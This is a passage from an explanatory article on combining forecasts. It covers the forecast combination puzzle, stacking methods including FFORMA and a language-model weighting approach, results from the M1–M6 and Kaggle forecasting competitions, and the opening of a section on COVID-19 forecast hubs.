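| 5% | 0.62 | 0.3% | 151 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 1.2% | 40 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 4.4% | 11 |

If the two forecasts are almost equally good, learning the weight takes a lot of data and improves the combined forecast very little. Real forecast errors are often correlated over time, which increases the amount of data needed.

Economists typically combine forecasts of similar accuracy and have short records of past errors. Under those conditions, plain averages have repeatedly done as well as or better than weights that should be better in theory. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing forecasts of economic growth in seven countries. Wang and colleagues describe a 2013 study of growth and unemployment forecasts in which few methods beat the plain average.

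*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. The paper's simulations support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecast errors and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. These weights vary less from sample to sample, although they are not optimal.

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) includes the estimation of weights in the theory of forecast combination. The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed, but estimated weights are random because they depend on the sample. If they are correlated with the forecasts, the combination can be biased even when every member is unbiased. The "optimal" combination is then not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even its own members.

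They illustrated this with artificial series in which each value depends on the previous two and on random noise. One forecast used only the last value, and the other used only the value before that. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times. The table gives error variances for three of their settings. The columns for the single forecasts and the ideal weight follow from their formulas.

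| Effect of the value two steps back | Better forecast alone | Other forecast alone | Ideal weight | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring correlation | Estimated, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2.316 | 5.263 | 2.205 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |
| −0.5 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.222 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| −0.1 | 1.010 | 1.253 | 1.009 | 1.077 | 1.068 | 1.049 |

Estimating the weight with the full formula raised the variance by about 4% in each case, compared with using the ideal weight. When the two forecasts were equally good, the estimated weight therefore did worse than equal weights. When one forecast was much better, the estimated weight cut the variance by 16% compared with equal weights, but by only 1% compared with the better forecast alone. The bias was negligible throughout, so the increase over the ideal weight in these simulations came from the variance of the estimated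 weights.

### Matching the best member or beating it

With an effect of −0.1, even the ideal weight would hardly have improved on the better forecast. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, call this situation "combining for adaptation", where the sensible goal is to match the best member without knowing in advance which one it is. In "combining for improvement", by contrast, a good combination can beat every member.

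In their examples, a plain average performs very differently in the two situations. Suppose one model knows the true relationship between sales and a predictor, while the other always forecasts the historical mean. If the predictor accounts for half the variance in sales, the average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error 25% higher than the better model's.

Suppose sales are the sum of two unrelated predictors and some noise, each with a variance of 1, and each model knows only one predictor. Each model has an error variance of 2, and the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 1.5. Adding the two forecasts would reduce it to 1, but this isn't possible if the weights must sum to one.

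Trying to beat the best member also takes more data than trying to match it. For K members and T past forecasts, Qian and colleagues give the unavoidable extra error from learning the best weights as proportional to K log(1 + T/K)/T, provided T is greater than K². For matching the best member, it is proportional to log(K)/T. With 11 members and 1,000 past forecasts, these expressions equal 0.050 and 0.0024. The constants that multiply them are unknown, so the twentyfold difference is only a rough guide.

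Qian and colleagues also doubt that the plain average is as robust as its reputation suggests. In many published studies, experts had already removed the poor forecasts, which left members that deserved similar weights. Adding a poor or redundant member can make the average much worse. Researchers may also be less likely to emphasise the plain average when it does badly, which would make the puzzle look more general than it is.

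Their remedy is to run several combining methods, including the plain average, and then combine the outputs with weights that adapt to past performance. In their simulations, this largely avoided the loss of accuracy from estimating weights and kept much of the gain when learned weights were useful.

Past errors can also mislead if the series changes. After a sudden shift in its level, a previously accurate model may be poor and one that had seemed useless may be the best. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, show that this can justify averaging all the candidates. They re-analysed Bates and Granger's airline data and suggest that combining worked there because of such shifts.

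### Differences too small to detect

A study that finds no significant difference between equal and learned weights may have too little data. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) simulated two forecasts whose optimal weights were 0.25 and 0.75, then tested whether the optimal combination beat equal weights. At every sample size below 1,000, the test detected the difference less than half the time.

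This is partly because the variance formula squares the error in the weight. Using a weight of 0.5 when the optimal weight is 0.25 adds only a sixteenth of D to the variance, and D is small when the forecasts are similar. Many published results in which learned weights failed to beat the average are therefore weak evidence that the two were equally good. But a difference that takes a thousand observations to detect may be too small to matter to a forecaster.

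Frazier and colleagues trace the puzzle to the usual two-step procedure, in which a forecaster fits each model separately and then chooses the weights. They propose a one-step procedure that fits the models' parameters and the weights together to minimise the combination's error. In an example with daily S&P 500 returns, the puzzle appeared for some models with the two-step procedure and disappeared with the one-step procedure.

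This remedy is hard to apply to neural ensembles. Fitting everything together means training all the members as one large model, which gives up the convenience of training them separately. It is also impossible if the forecaster cannot change the members' parameters, as with a pretrained model available only through an online service.

### Stacking and FFORMA

Stacking means training another model, the stacker, to combine the members' forecasts. The stacker has to learn from forecasts of data that the members did not train on, because otherwise it would favour members that overfit.

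For hourly series with a horizon of 48 hours, a forecaster might proceed as follows:

1. Hide the last 240 hours of the training data, which make up five windows of 48 hours.
2. Train every member on the remaining hours and forecast the first hidden window.
3. Add that window to the training data, retrain the members and forecast the next one, until all five windows have forecasts.
4. Train the stacker to turn the members' forecasts for these windows into the actual values.

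A simple stacker learns one weight per member and uses those weights for every series. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) lets the weights depend on the series. The method, which came second in the M4 competition, calculates features such as the strength of trend and seasonality for each series in a large collection. A model based on decision trees then learns to predict weights from those features, and is trained to minimise the combined forecast's average error. For a new series, the forecaster only has to calculate the features, get the weights from the trained model and combine the members' forecasts.

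FFORMA combines nine statistical methods. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (Ankile and Krange, 2022) reports that its OWA was 14% lower than a plain average of the nine. If that 14% and FFORMA's OWA of 0.838 both come from the M4 test data, the plain average scored about 0.97, worse than the 0.897 of Theta alone. That would make the average a weak benchmark, probably because the nine methods include some very simple ones.

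Ankile and Krange also calculated the best possible weights for each series in hindsight. With FFORMA's nine methods, these weights gave a mean MASE of 0.944, compared with 1.053 for the best single method for each series. A single method was best on 34% of the series.

Hindsight figures like these are a poor guide to choosing ensemble members. When Ankile and Krange added five methods, the ideal MASE on their validation data fell from 1.077 to 0.883. Two of the additions were regressions for the 1st and 99th percentiles, which nearly always forecast too low and too high, respectively. With one such forecast on each side of the actual value, hindsight weights can match that value almost exactly at any one step, but a forecaster could not know those weights in advance.

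### Thirty-three ways to combine eleven models

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, by Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (November 2025), reports the largest recent test of learned weights. The test uses 50 datasets with about 90,000 series and 110 million observations, on subjects such as electricity use, traffic, retail sales and disease.

The 11 members were three statistical methods (the seasonal repeat, exponential smoothing and Theta), five neural networks, two methods based on decision trees, and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt. All used default settings. Bosch and colleagues generated training data for the stackers from five windows per series, as in the steps above, and compared 33 ways of combining the forecasts:

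- Two were the plain mean and median.
- One picked the member with the lowest validation error.
- Three set weights directly from validation errors, so that more accurate members counted for more.
- Three built an ensemble greedily. They repeatedly added whichever member most reduced the validation error, and could add the same one again. A member chosen in 6 of 10 rounds gets a weight of 0.6.
- Eighteen were linear models that learned the weights by minimising validation error. Some had one weight per member, while others had separate weights for each series, future step or quantile.
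- Four were nonlinear models, based on decision trees or neural networks.
- Two were multi-layer methods, which trained 14 of these combiners and then either picked one or combined their outputs greedily.

The researchers scored point forecasts with MASE and also scored forecasts of nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The table shows the best method of each type. Errors are relative to the plain median. The last error column comes from a repeat of the experiment without the five strongest members.

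| Method | Quantiles, 11 members | Points, 11 members | Quantiles, 6 weaker members | Median extra training time (quantiles, 11 members) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 s |
| Pick one member | 1.001 | 1.026 | 1.058 | 2 s |
| Weights from validation errors | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2 s |
| Greedy ensemble | 0.952 | 0.975 | 0.990 | 11 s |
| Linear model | 0.947 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 11 s |
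| Nonlinear model | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.002 | 27 s |
| Pick one combiner | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.982 | 484 s |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 721 s |

Multi-layer stacking had the lowest average error in all three tests. With 11 members, its error was 0.2% lower than the linear model's on quantile forecasts and 2% lower on point forecasts, but it added more than 60 times as much training time. The added time was 12 minutes, which is still short compared with training the members five times.

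The best linear model for point forecasts was one of the simplest, with a single set of 11 positive weights that summed to one and applied to every series in a dataset. The nonlinear models were far more flexible but did worse overall than the plain median in every test, though they did better on some individual datasets.

Among the eight methods in the table, multi-layer stacking was the most accurate on 20 of the 50 datasets for quantile forecasts and 17 for point forecasts. The plain median was the most accurate on three datasets for quantile forecasts and seven for point forecasts. Multi-layer stacking tended to do badly on the 11 datasets where the combiners' accuracy varied most.

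Bosch and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the 0.2% gap between multi-layer stacking and the linear model could easily be luck. A gain of about 5% averaged over 50 datasets is unlikely to be. However, the datasets are not all independent. Six record energy use in buildings from the same project, and five come from M4. The researchers also used the test results to choose which of the 18 linear models to report, which probably makes the linear result look slightly better than it should. They chose the 14 combiners for multi-layer stacking in advance.

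### How weak members handicap the median

A median resists a few bad forecasts, but it still shifts if they all err in the same direction. Suppose the actual value is 100 and seven good members forecast 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103. Their median is 100. If four weak members all forecast below 90, the median of the 11 forecasts drops to 98. Learned weights can avoid this by giving the weak members almost no weight.

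The test without the five strongest members suggests that much of the learned methods' advantage came from identifying those five. Without them, the linear model's gain over the median fell from 5.3% to 2.2%, and the greedy ensemble's from 4.8% to 1.0%. The six remaining members, the three statistical methods and three neural networks, differed less in quality.

Multi-layer stacking kept nearly all of its advantage in that test, gaining 5.3% compared with 5.5% for all 11 members. Some of its combiners have weights that need not sum to one, and others are nonlinear, so they can correct biases that the members share. For example, if the members all forecast 5% too low, a combiner can scale them up. Stacking may therefore have worked partly as an additional forecasting model, but Bosch and colleagues did not test this explanation.

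Their comparison doesn't include a plain average of the few members with the lowest validation errors. Such an average takes hardly more effort than a median of all 11, and it would exclude the weakest members without learning any weights. In the power-quality study by Domagk and colleagues, the best of 988 ensembles was a median of the four most accurate models. The linear model's advantage would probably be smaller against such an average.

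Chronos-Bolt may also have had an unfair advantage. The datasets come from the papers that introduced Chronos and Moirai, so Chronos-Bolt may have been trained on some of them. If so, the stackers would have learned to rely on a model that would do worse on new data. The test with six members excludes Chronos-Bolt, so its smaller gains for the linear and greedy methods are more trustworthy.

### Where the puzzle still holds

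Bosch and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the forecast combination puzzle. The results show that the puzzle is not a general law, but they also fit its main explanation. On one electricity dataset, for example, the stackers could learn from 77,040 errors per member (321 series × 48 steps × 5 windows). Many of these errors are correlated, but they still provide far more information than 30 observations of a single economic series. The members also differed a lot in quality, so there was more to gain from unequal weights.

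Estimation error mattered even with this much data. The most flexible combiners performed worse than the median, and the best linear model for point forecasts was a restricted one. Selecting a single member worked best when the choice was based on only the latest validation window, which suggests that older errors were less relevant.

Equal weights therefore remain sensible for a single short series, or for members of similar accuracy. The N-BEATS ensembles fit the second case because their members share one design and make highly correlated errors. Stacking the full generic ensemble with five validation windows would also raise its training time from 196 hours to about 980. Learned weights are more promising for a mix of model types on a large collection of series, particularly if some members are much weaker and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

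### A language model that chooses the weights

*REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) trains a small open language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to choose new weights for each forecast. Like FFORMA, the method bases the weights on features of the series, but it describes those features in text. The model receives this description, descriptions of the members, and the average of the best weights for the three most similar stretches of past data. It writes out a line of reasoning and then gives the weights as percentages.

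Zhang and colleagues trained it in two stages. It first learned to imitate written explanations of the weights that would have been best in hindsight. It then produced several answers for each example and received a reward for each:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{1}{1+20\,\delta}$$

Here δ is the combination's squared error minus that of the hindsight weights. This part of the reward is 0.83 when δ is 0.01, 0.33 when δ is 0.1, and close to zero when δ is very large. The full reward also includes smaller terms for closeness to the hindsight weights and for correct formatting. Because the reward cannot fall below zero, one terrible answer does not obscure the differences between good ones.

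The table shows the mean squared error averaged over eight datasets. One pool contains four pretrained models, and the other contains four smaller networks. The fixed weights minimise past squared error and stay the same for every forecast in a dataset.

| Method | Pretrained models | Smaller networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.190 | 0.317 |
| Best single model | 0.175 | 0.211 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.160 | 0.135 |
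| Best language model without special training | 0.159 | 0.171 |
| REATS | 0.138 | 0.108 |

With the pretrained models, REATS had 13% less squared error than the best fixed weights, or about 7% less typical error. Zhang and colleagues report that it won on all eight datasets.

The 20% reduction in squared error with the smaller networks is much less convincing, because 86% of it comes from a single weather dataset. Without that dataset, the reduction is 3.5%. On road traffic, REATS had 23% more squared error than the best single network.

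The plain mean was also easy to beat in the second pool, because the worst network's average squared error was eight times that of the best. Zhang and colleagues did not test a median, which that network would have affected much less.

The researchers also applied the language model trained on the smaller networks to four pretrained models not used in its training. Its squared error was 8% lower than that of the best fixed weights, which suggests that it had learned more than which particular networks to rely on. But the researchers first rebuilt its collection of past examples using the new models' forecasts, and a forecaster would need to do the same.

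Choosing the weights took about 1.1 seconds per forecast. At that rate, choosing them for M4's 100,000 series one at a time would take about 31 hours, while applying fixed weights takes almost no time.

Zhang and colleagues present the language model's written reasoning as a way for users to understand the weights. Removing it raised the squared error from 0.108 to 0.115 with the smaller networks, so producing the text seems to help. But the training explanations came from templates that started with the hindsight weights and supplied plausible reasons for them. The model may therefore have learned to write convincing justifications that do not describe how it chose its weights.

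## What forecasting competitions show

Combined forecasts took most of the leading places in M4 in 2018, and plain averages of several models took the top three in M5 in 2020. Entrants in both contests submitted their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, so nobody could fit an ensemble to the test data. But the leading teams also differed from the rest in how they prepared the data, designed their models and checked them, so the rankings alone don't show how much of their lead came from averaging.

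### What a blind contest can test

The M competitions are public forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. In most of them, the organisers released the history of each time series but withheld the final stretch. They also withheld anything that would identify the series, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues explain in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023).

Later benchmark tests lack that protection. They include N-BEATS's test on M4, where it scored 0.795, and Zanotti's test of model averages on data from VN1, a 2024 retail contest.

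A contest also tests how well entrants choose among their own forecasts, which benchmark papers often leave out, because each entrant has to commit to one. According to *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), 415 of the 5,507 teams in M5 beat the best simple benchmark. Another 257 had submitted a forecast that would have beaten it but had a different final entry. Some of those better forecasts were probably lucky, since a team that submits many versions will often find afterwards that one of them did well.

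Contests are much weaker evidence on why an entry did well, partly because effort varies a great deal between teams. M6 ran for a year, and 163 teams were eligible for its main prizes. Only 26 of them submitted new forecasts in all 12 rounds, while 39 submitted only once. All five winners of the forecasting prizes were among the 26, although across all teams the number of submissions had little to do with performance. If hard-working teams are also more likely to build ensembles, ensembles will rank well even if averaging doesn't improve the forecasts.

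Winners are also partly lucky. Suppose 50 entrants are equally skilled and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1%. The winner would typically finish about 2.2% ahead of the average entrant, which is more than the gap between first and second place in M5. Chance mattered less in M4 because it had 100,000 largely unrelated series, whereas M5 tested a single month of sales at one retailer.

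In a forecasting competition, the organisers' benchmarks give the clearest evidence on combining models, because the same people run the combination and each of its members on the same data. In M5, the average of the exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts was more accurate than either method alone.

### M1 to M3

M1 compared up to 24 methods on as many as 1,001 series. According to Ankile and Krange's summary, combinations beat their members on average and did well against the other methods. A simple average also beat a more complex weighted one, an early example of the forecast combination puzzle. M2 (1993) had only 29 series but ran in real time, with human forecasters taking part, and led to much the same conclusions.

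M3 (2000) again used a large collection, the 3,003 series described earlier. Combinations again beat their members on average, but the most accurate method was Theta. Its sMAPE was about 4% below that of Comb, an average of three versions of exponential smoothing. Theta is itself a small combination, so this was not a clear victory for a single model.

Makridakis and colleagues later reported that Theta beat the Naive 2 benchmark in M3 by 2.46%. This must mean percentage points of sMAPE, because they also reported that Theta beat ARIMA by 1%, and the sMAPE scores of Theta and ARIMA are about one point apart. Theta's sMAPE was about 13, so its error was about 16% lower than Naive 2's.

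Hibon and Evgeniou (2005), in *To combine or not to combine*, used the M3 data to compare single methods with combinations. When they used a simple rule to choose among the candidates, the combinations it selected were significantly more accurate than the single methods it selected, and their accuracy varied less. The best single methods and the best combinations were equally accurate on average across the series, but Hibon and Evgeniou identified these from the test results, which a forecaster does not have in advance.

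Hibon and Evgeniou concluded that the advantage of combining methods is lower risk than selecting a single one. Suppose three single methods have errors of 12, 14 and 16, and three combinations have errors of 12, 12.5 and 13. The best single method and the best combination are equally accurate, but a forecaster who picks at random can expect an error of 14 from a single method and 12.5 from a combination. The largest possible error is 16 with a single method and 13 with a combination.

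The result concerns older methods and short series, but the reasoning does not depend on either. It is another reason to compare a combination with the model a forecaster would otherwise have chosen, rather than with the member that turned out to be most accurate.

### Neural networks in M3 and NN3

Only one neural-network researcher entered the M3 forecasting competition, and that entry did badly. Crone, Nikolopoulos and Hibon therefore organised NN3, a contest in which neural methods forecast 111 series from the same sources. The best networks did about as well as the best established methods but needed far more computation, and many networks did considerably worse than simple methods.

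When NN3 was held, forecasters mostly trained a separate network on each series, and many M3 series have fewer than 50 observations. NN3 is therefore weak evidence about global networks such as N-BEATS.

### M4: combinations in most of the leading places

The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 50 of M4's 248 participants submitted complete forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues classify 12 of the 17 most accurate methods as combinations, mostly of statistical methods. They class the winner separately as a hybrid, though it was also an ensemble. The count would be more informative alongside the share of combinations among lower-ranked entries, because combinations would fill the top places anyway if nearly everyone had submitted one.

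The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, had an OWA of 0.821. Its basic model joins exponential smoothing to a recurrent network:

1. Exponential smoothing formulas track the level and seasonal pattern of each series.
2. The model divides the series by both, which leaves a smoother series on a common scale.
3. A recurrent network, trained on many series, forecasts the adjusted series.
4. The model multiplies the level and seasonal pattern back in.

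Forecasters usually do the first two steps separately, before training a network. In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks for time series forecasting*, Smyl (2020) instead fitted the smoothing parameters and the network's weights together to minimise the final forecast error. He considers this one of the most important reasons for the method's success. He also averaged models at the three levels described earlier. The contest results don't show how much of the lead came from the hybrid design and how much from the averaging.

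FFORMA, the feature-based weighting method described earlier, came second with an OWA of 0.838. The organisers say it combines eight methods, seven statistical and one machine-learning, but its designers count nine. Judging by the titles listed in the *M4 Forecast Competition Summary*, the next four places also went to combinations. *A combination-based forecasting method for the M4-competition* describes the fourth-placed entry, which ranked second on sMAPE alone.

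The sixth-placed entry is the most useful for a forecaster with little time. Petropoulos and Svetunkov took the median of four standard statistical methods. Makridakis and colleagues report that the winner's sMAPE was 9.4% better than that of Comb, a simpler average, and that each of the top six entries beat Comb by more than 5%. The median therefore achieved more than half of the winner's improvement over Comb.

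In the M4 competition, the six entries that used only machine learning ranked 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th. None beat the Comb benchmark, and only one beat the Naive 2 benchmark. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) describes the group as pure machine-learning methods or combinations of them. Some entries were therefore ensembles, but averaging did not make up for their weak members.

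These rankings are weak evidence about neural networks in general. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* argues that "statistical" in such comparisons mostly means exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" can mean almost any other method. Whether a method learns from one series or many may matter more than which label it gets. The top two M4 entries both learned from many series, and N-BEATS, a pure neural network, later scored better than either.

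Shortly before the M4 results came out, *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared the two groups on 1,045 monthly M3 series and found the statistical methods more accurate. Four years later, the mixture of 200 networks described earlier beat an average of two statistical methods on a set of the same size.

### The Kaggle contests

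Kaggle, an online platform for data-science contests, had hosted at least six business forecasting competitions before M5. Their daily and weekly series were harder to predict than those in M3 and M4 and often contained many zeros. Most also included other information, such as holidays or the store a series belonged to.

Ensembles of global models tended to beat local models in these contests, and the strongest methods were neural networks and boosted decision trees such as XGBoost. The winners of contests on grocery sales in Ecuador and restaurant visits in Japan both based their models on LightGBM, a fast program for boosted trees.

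The Kaggle results support M4's findings on combining models, but they have the same weakness. Kaggle teams commonly average several models as a last step, so an ensemble may rank first simply because most serious entrants submit one.

### M5: three averages and two single models

M5 also ran on Kaggle, where entrants forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales for 3,049 products in ten stores. The organisers scored the forecasts at 12 levels, from one series for total sales down to 30,490 series, one for each product in each store. They used RMSSE and gave more weight to series with higher sales in dollars. Each level counted for a twelfth of the final score, so the total sales series counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

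The table describes the top five entries. The best simple benchmark scored about 0.670. It used exponential smoothing to forecast each product in each store, then added up the forecasts.

| Place | Score | Models averaged per series | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 6 | LightGBM, trained on different groupings of the data |
| 2 | 0.528 | 5 | LightGBM by store, adjusted with N-BEATS forecasts |
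| 3 | 0.536 | 43 | Recurrent networks (LSTMs) |
| 4 | 0.536 | 1 | LightGBM, one model for each store and week ahead |
| 5 | 0.536 | 1 | LightGBM by department, adjusted to recent sales |

The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate at a South Korean university. Im trained 220 models, each on data from a single store, one product category in a store or one department in a store. Half were recursive, using each day's forecast as an input for the next day's, and half forecast each day without using earlier forecasts. Six models applied to each product-store series, two each for its store, category and department, and Im took the mean of their forecasts.

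Im chose this mixture by measuring both the average and the spread of the errors on past data used for validation. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, and combining them with the others gave forecasts that were both accurate and stable. Hibon and Evgeniou described the same trade-off.

The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, used N-BEATS to adjust forecasts made by LightGBM. His LightGBM models forecast individual products from calendar and price data, without past sales. N-BEATS forecast the five highest aggregation levels from past sales alone, and Anderer scaled the product forecasts to bring their totals into line with the N-BEATS forecasts. The final forecast was the mean of five versions with different estimates of the trend. LightGBM produced every product forecast, so Chatigny and colleagues overstate the part N-BEATS played when they call it the core of this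 entry.

The results by level are consistent with N-BEATS improving forecasts at the highest levels. Of the 50 leading teams, Anderer had the lowest error on four of the six highest levels but ranked 48th on product-store sales, where Im's entry ranked 11th. The team placed sixth overall was the most accurate on product-store sales and would have better suited a retailer who needs forecasts at that level, though the leading teams were close together and improved only slightly on the benchmark.

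The third-placed team averaged 43 networks but had trained only 12. The others were copies saved at different points near the end of training, which adds members with little extra computation. Networks from the same training run are usually very similar, so the 43 probably varied much less than 43 separately trained networks would have.

The fourth and fifth teams used a single model for each forecast instead of averaging several. Masanori Miyahara trained 40 models, one for each store and week of the forecast horizon. Alan Lahoud trained seven, one for each department. Both scores match that of the 43 networks to three decimal places.

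Only 17 of the top 50 teams described their methods. *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, 2022) gives this figure for M4, apparently by mistake. The organisers report that nine of the 17 combined different models, nearly always with equal weights. That is a lower share than in M4, and the share among the other 5,490 teams is unknown.

### How an average of the M5 leaders would have placed

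A plain average of the five leading teams' forecasts would have finished third or better in M5. The score is a weighted average of RMSSEs, each of which is convex, so the average forecast cannot score worse than the teams' mean score:

$$\frac{0.520+0.528+0.536+0.536+0.536}{5}=0.531$$

This worst case, which falls between second and third place, would occur only if averaging cancelled none of the teams' errors. To win, the average had to score about 2% below 0.531. By the correlation formula, the average of five equally accurate teams would achieve that if their errors had a correlation below about 0.95. Two of the five teams used quite different methods from the rest, so the average would quite possibly have won.

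The same calculation for all 50 leading teams guarantees a score of only 0.558, which would have placed between 21st and 25th. The actual score would have been better, but the guarantee weakens as less accurate teams join.

A forecaster could not have used either average, because the leading teams became known only after the contest. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, ran a test closer to a real decision. They used forecasts from the top 5 to 50 teams for 154 series at the nine highest levels and scored them on the last seven of the 28 days. The two alternatives were the plain mean and, for each series, the forecast from the team that had been most accurate in the previous week.

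| Teams available | Plain mean | Best team in the previous week | Reduction from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.381 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.396 | 11% |
| 15 | 0.351 | 0.397 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.390 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 5% |

Averaging clearly beat picking the recent leader. The comparison somewhat favors averaging, because one week is a short record for choosing a leader and the official ranking that defined each group already included the test days. The mean was also compared only with a chosen team, so the result does not establish whether it would have beaten Im's entry.

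Increasing the number of teams from 5 to 50 raised the error of the plain mean by 6%. Adding weaker members had the same effect in Zanotti's retail experiments.

Learned weights gave mixed results with only 21 days of past errors. An unrestricted regression did much worse than the mean, with an error of 0.430 for 5 teams and 2.314 for 20, because it had almost as many weights to estimate as days to learn from. Su and colleagues' method did 2% to 6% better than the mean in every group. It keeps all weights positive, starts from weights based on past accuracy and reduces the weight of any team whose current forecast is far from the others'.

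The average of all the forecasts in a contest rarely beats every participant. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, treated 15,455 rounds of a survey of American economic forecasters as separate contests. The mean forecast beat every participant in about 1.5% of them, and the median did so in 2.6%. The mean beat most participants in 67% of the contests. The median never does worse than the majority, as explained earlier.

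The average error was 15% for the winners, 20% for both the mean and the median, and 31% for an ARIMA model. The winners' figure is the average error of whoever happened to be closest in each contest, so it is not a realistic target.

### M6: forecasts of financial assets

M6, the most recent competition in the series with published results, ran live from March 2022 to early 2023. Every four weeks, teams forecast how the returns of 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares, would rank against each other. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the ranking. Teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes existed, so leakage was impossible.

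The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities. If F is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in group j or lower, and Q is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{RPS}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(Q_j-F_j)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The benchmark gave each fifth a probability of 0.2, which scores 0.16 on average. Only 38 of the 163 eligible teams beat it over the year.

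Three teams beat it in all 12 months. If each of the 163 teams had an even chance every month and the months were independent, the expected number of such teams would be 163/4,096, or 0.04. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain all three, even in a market where prices are hard to predict.

Makridakis and colleagues report that averages of the top teams' forecasts beat the best participant's forecasts. Because the score is a sum of squared errors, the ambiguity decomposition applies exactly, so the average forecast had to score better than the teams did on average.

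Part of such a gain can come simply from averaging making forecasts less extreme. Suppose one team is certain that an asset will finish in the top fifth and another is certain that it will finish in the bottom fifth, but neither has any information about the outcome and all five groups are equally likely. Each team's expected score is 0.40. The average of their forecasts scores 0.20 whatever happens, although it is no more informative and is still worse than the benchmark.

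The combination beat even the best participant, who had already scored better than 0.16. Caution cannot explain that result, so the leading teams' forecasts must have contained some useful information and errors that partly cancelled. But the organisers chose the leading teams after seeing a year of results. An investor choosing which teams to average at the start of the year would probably have gained less, because three quarters of the field did no better than the benchmark.

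### Single models that did well and ensembles that failed

Miyahara's and Lahoud's entries in M5 are the clearest cases of single models doing as well as ensembles. Both learned from very large samples. Each store sold up to 3,049 products over 1,913 days, so a model for one store could learn from as many as 5.8 million daily sales figures. With so much data, retraining a model probably changes its forecasts little, so averaging several versions would remove little error.

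Both also used prices, promotions and special events. In the organisers' benchmarks, adding promotions and events improved one version of exponential smoothing by 6%, and adding further variables improved ARIMA by 13%. Those gains are similar to or larger than the estimated gain from averaging N-BEATS networks on M4, so a team that found a better input could overtake one that averaged more models.

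Neither team submitted an averaged version for comparison, so their results do not show whether averaging would have helped. Im's winning entry used the same program and similar inputs, and scored 3% better. Some of that difference may have come from averaging six models, but Im also trained on different groupings of the data.

The machine-learning combinations in M4 did badly because their members were inaccurate on this kind of data, and averaging could not remove the errors they shared. The regression that Su and colleagues tested did badly for a different reason. Its members were strong, all from the top 50 of 5,507 teams, but it had too little data to estimate their weights. A plain mean of the same forecasts would have avoided that failure.

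## Pooled forecasts from independent teams in live use

Epidemic forecast hubs combine forecasts from separate teams before anyone knows the outcome, whereas researchers averaged the leading M5 and M6 teams' forecasts only after those contests, when they knew who had led. Every week, the teams send in forecasts of cases, deaths or hospital admissions, and the hub publishes a combination. In the best-documented project, on COVID-19 deaths in the United States, the combination had 31% less error than the median model and 3% less than the best one. It did poorly when the epidemic changed direction, because most teams then made the same mistake.

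### Why live forecasts are a separate test

Tests on past data make forecasting look easier than it is. Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to forecast*, point out that even with a rolling origin, researchers design their models knowing how the whole series turned out. They also work with corrected data and without a deadline.

In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) warn that weights learned from corrected data can give an ensemble a substantial advantage that it would not have had when the forecasts were made. They show that two teams' forecasts for Ohio from a Monday in mid-February 2021 differed by orders of magnitude, when the data contained a large spike in reported deaths. Within a week, the data provider had spread the spike over earlier dates.

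The members of a hub's ensemble also differ more than networks trained with different random seeds. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 26 models from outside teams. Some simulated how infection spreads, while others mostly extended recent trends. Ten used data on hospital patients, nine used data on people's movements, and seven assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. But 24 of the 26 used reported cases, so the teams were not statistically independent.

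Teams could not see the outcomes when forecasting, except for the 6% of forecasts they submitted or changed more than a day after the deadline. They said they were correcting mistakes in their code and had used no newer data.

### How the US hub combined and scored forecasts

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

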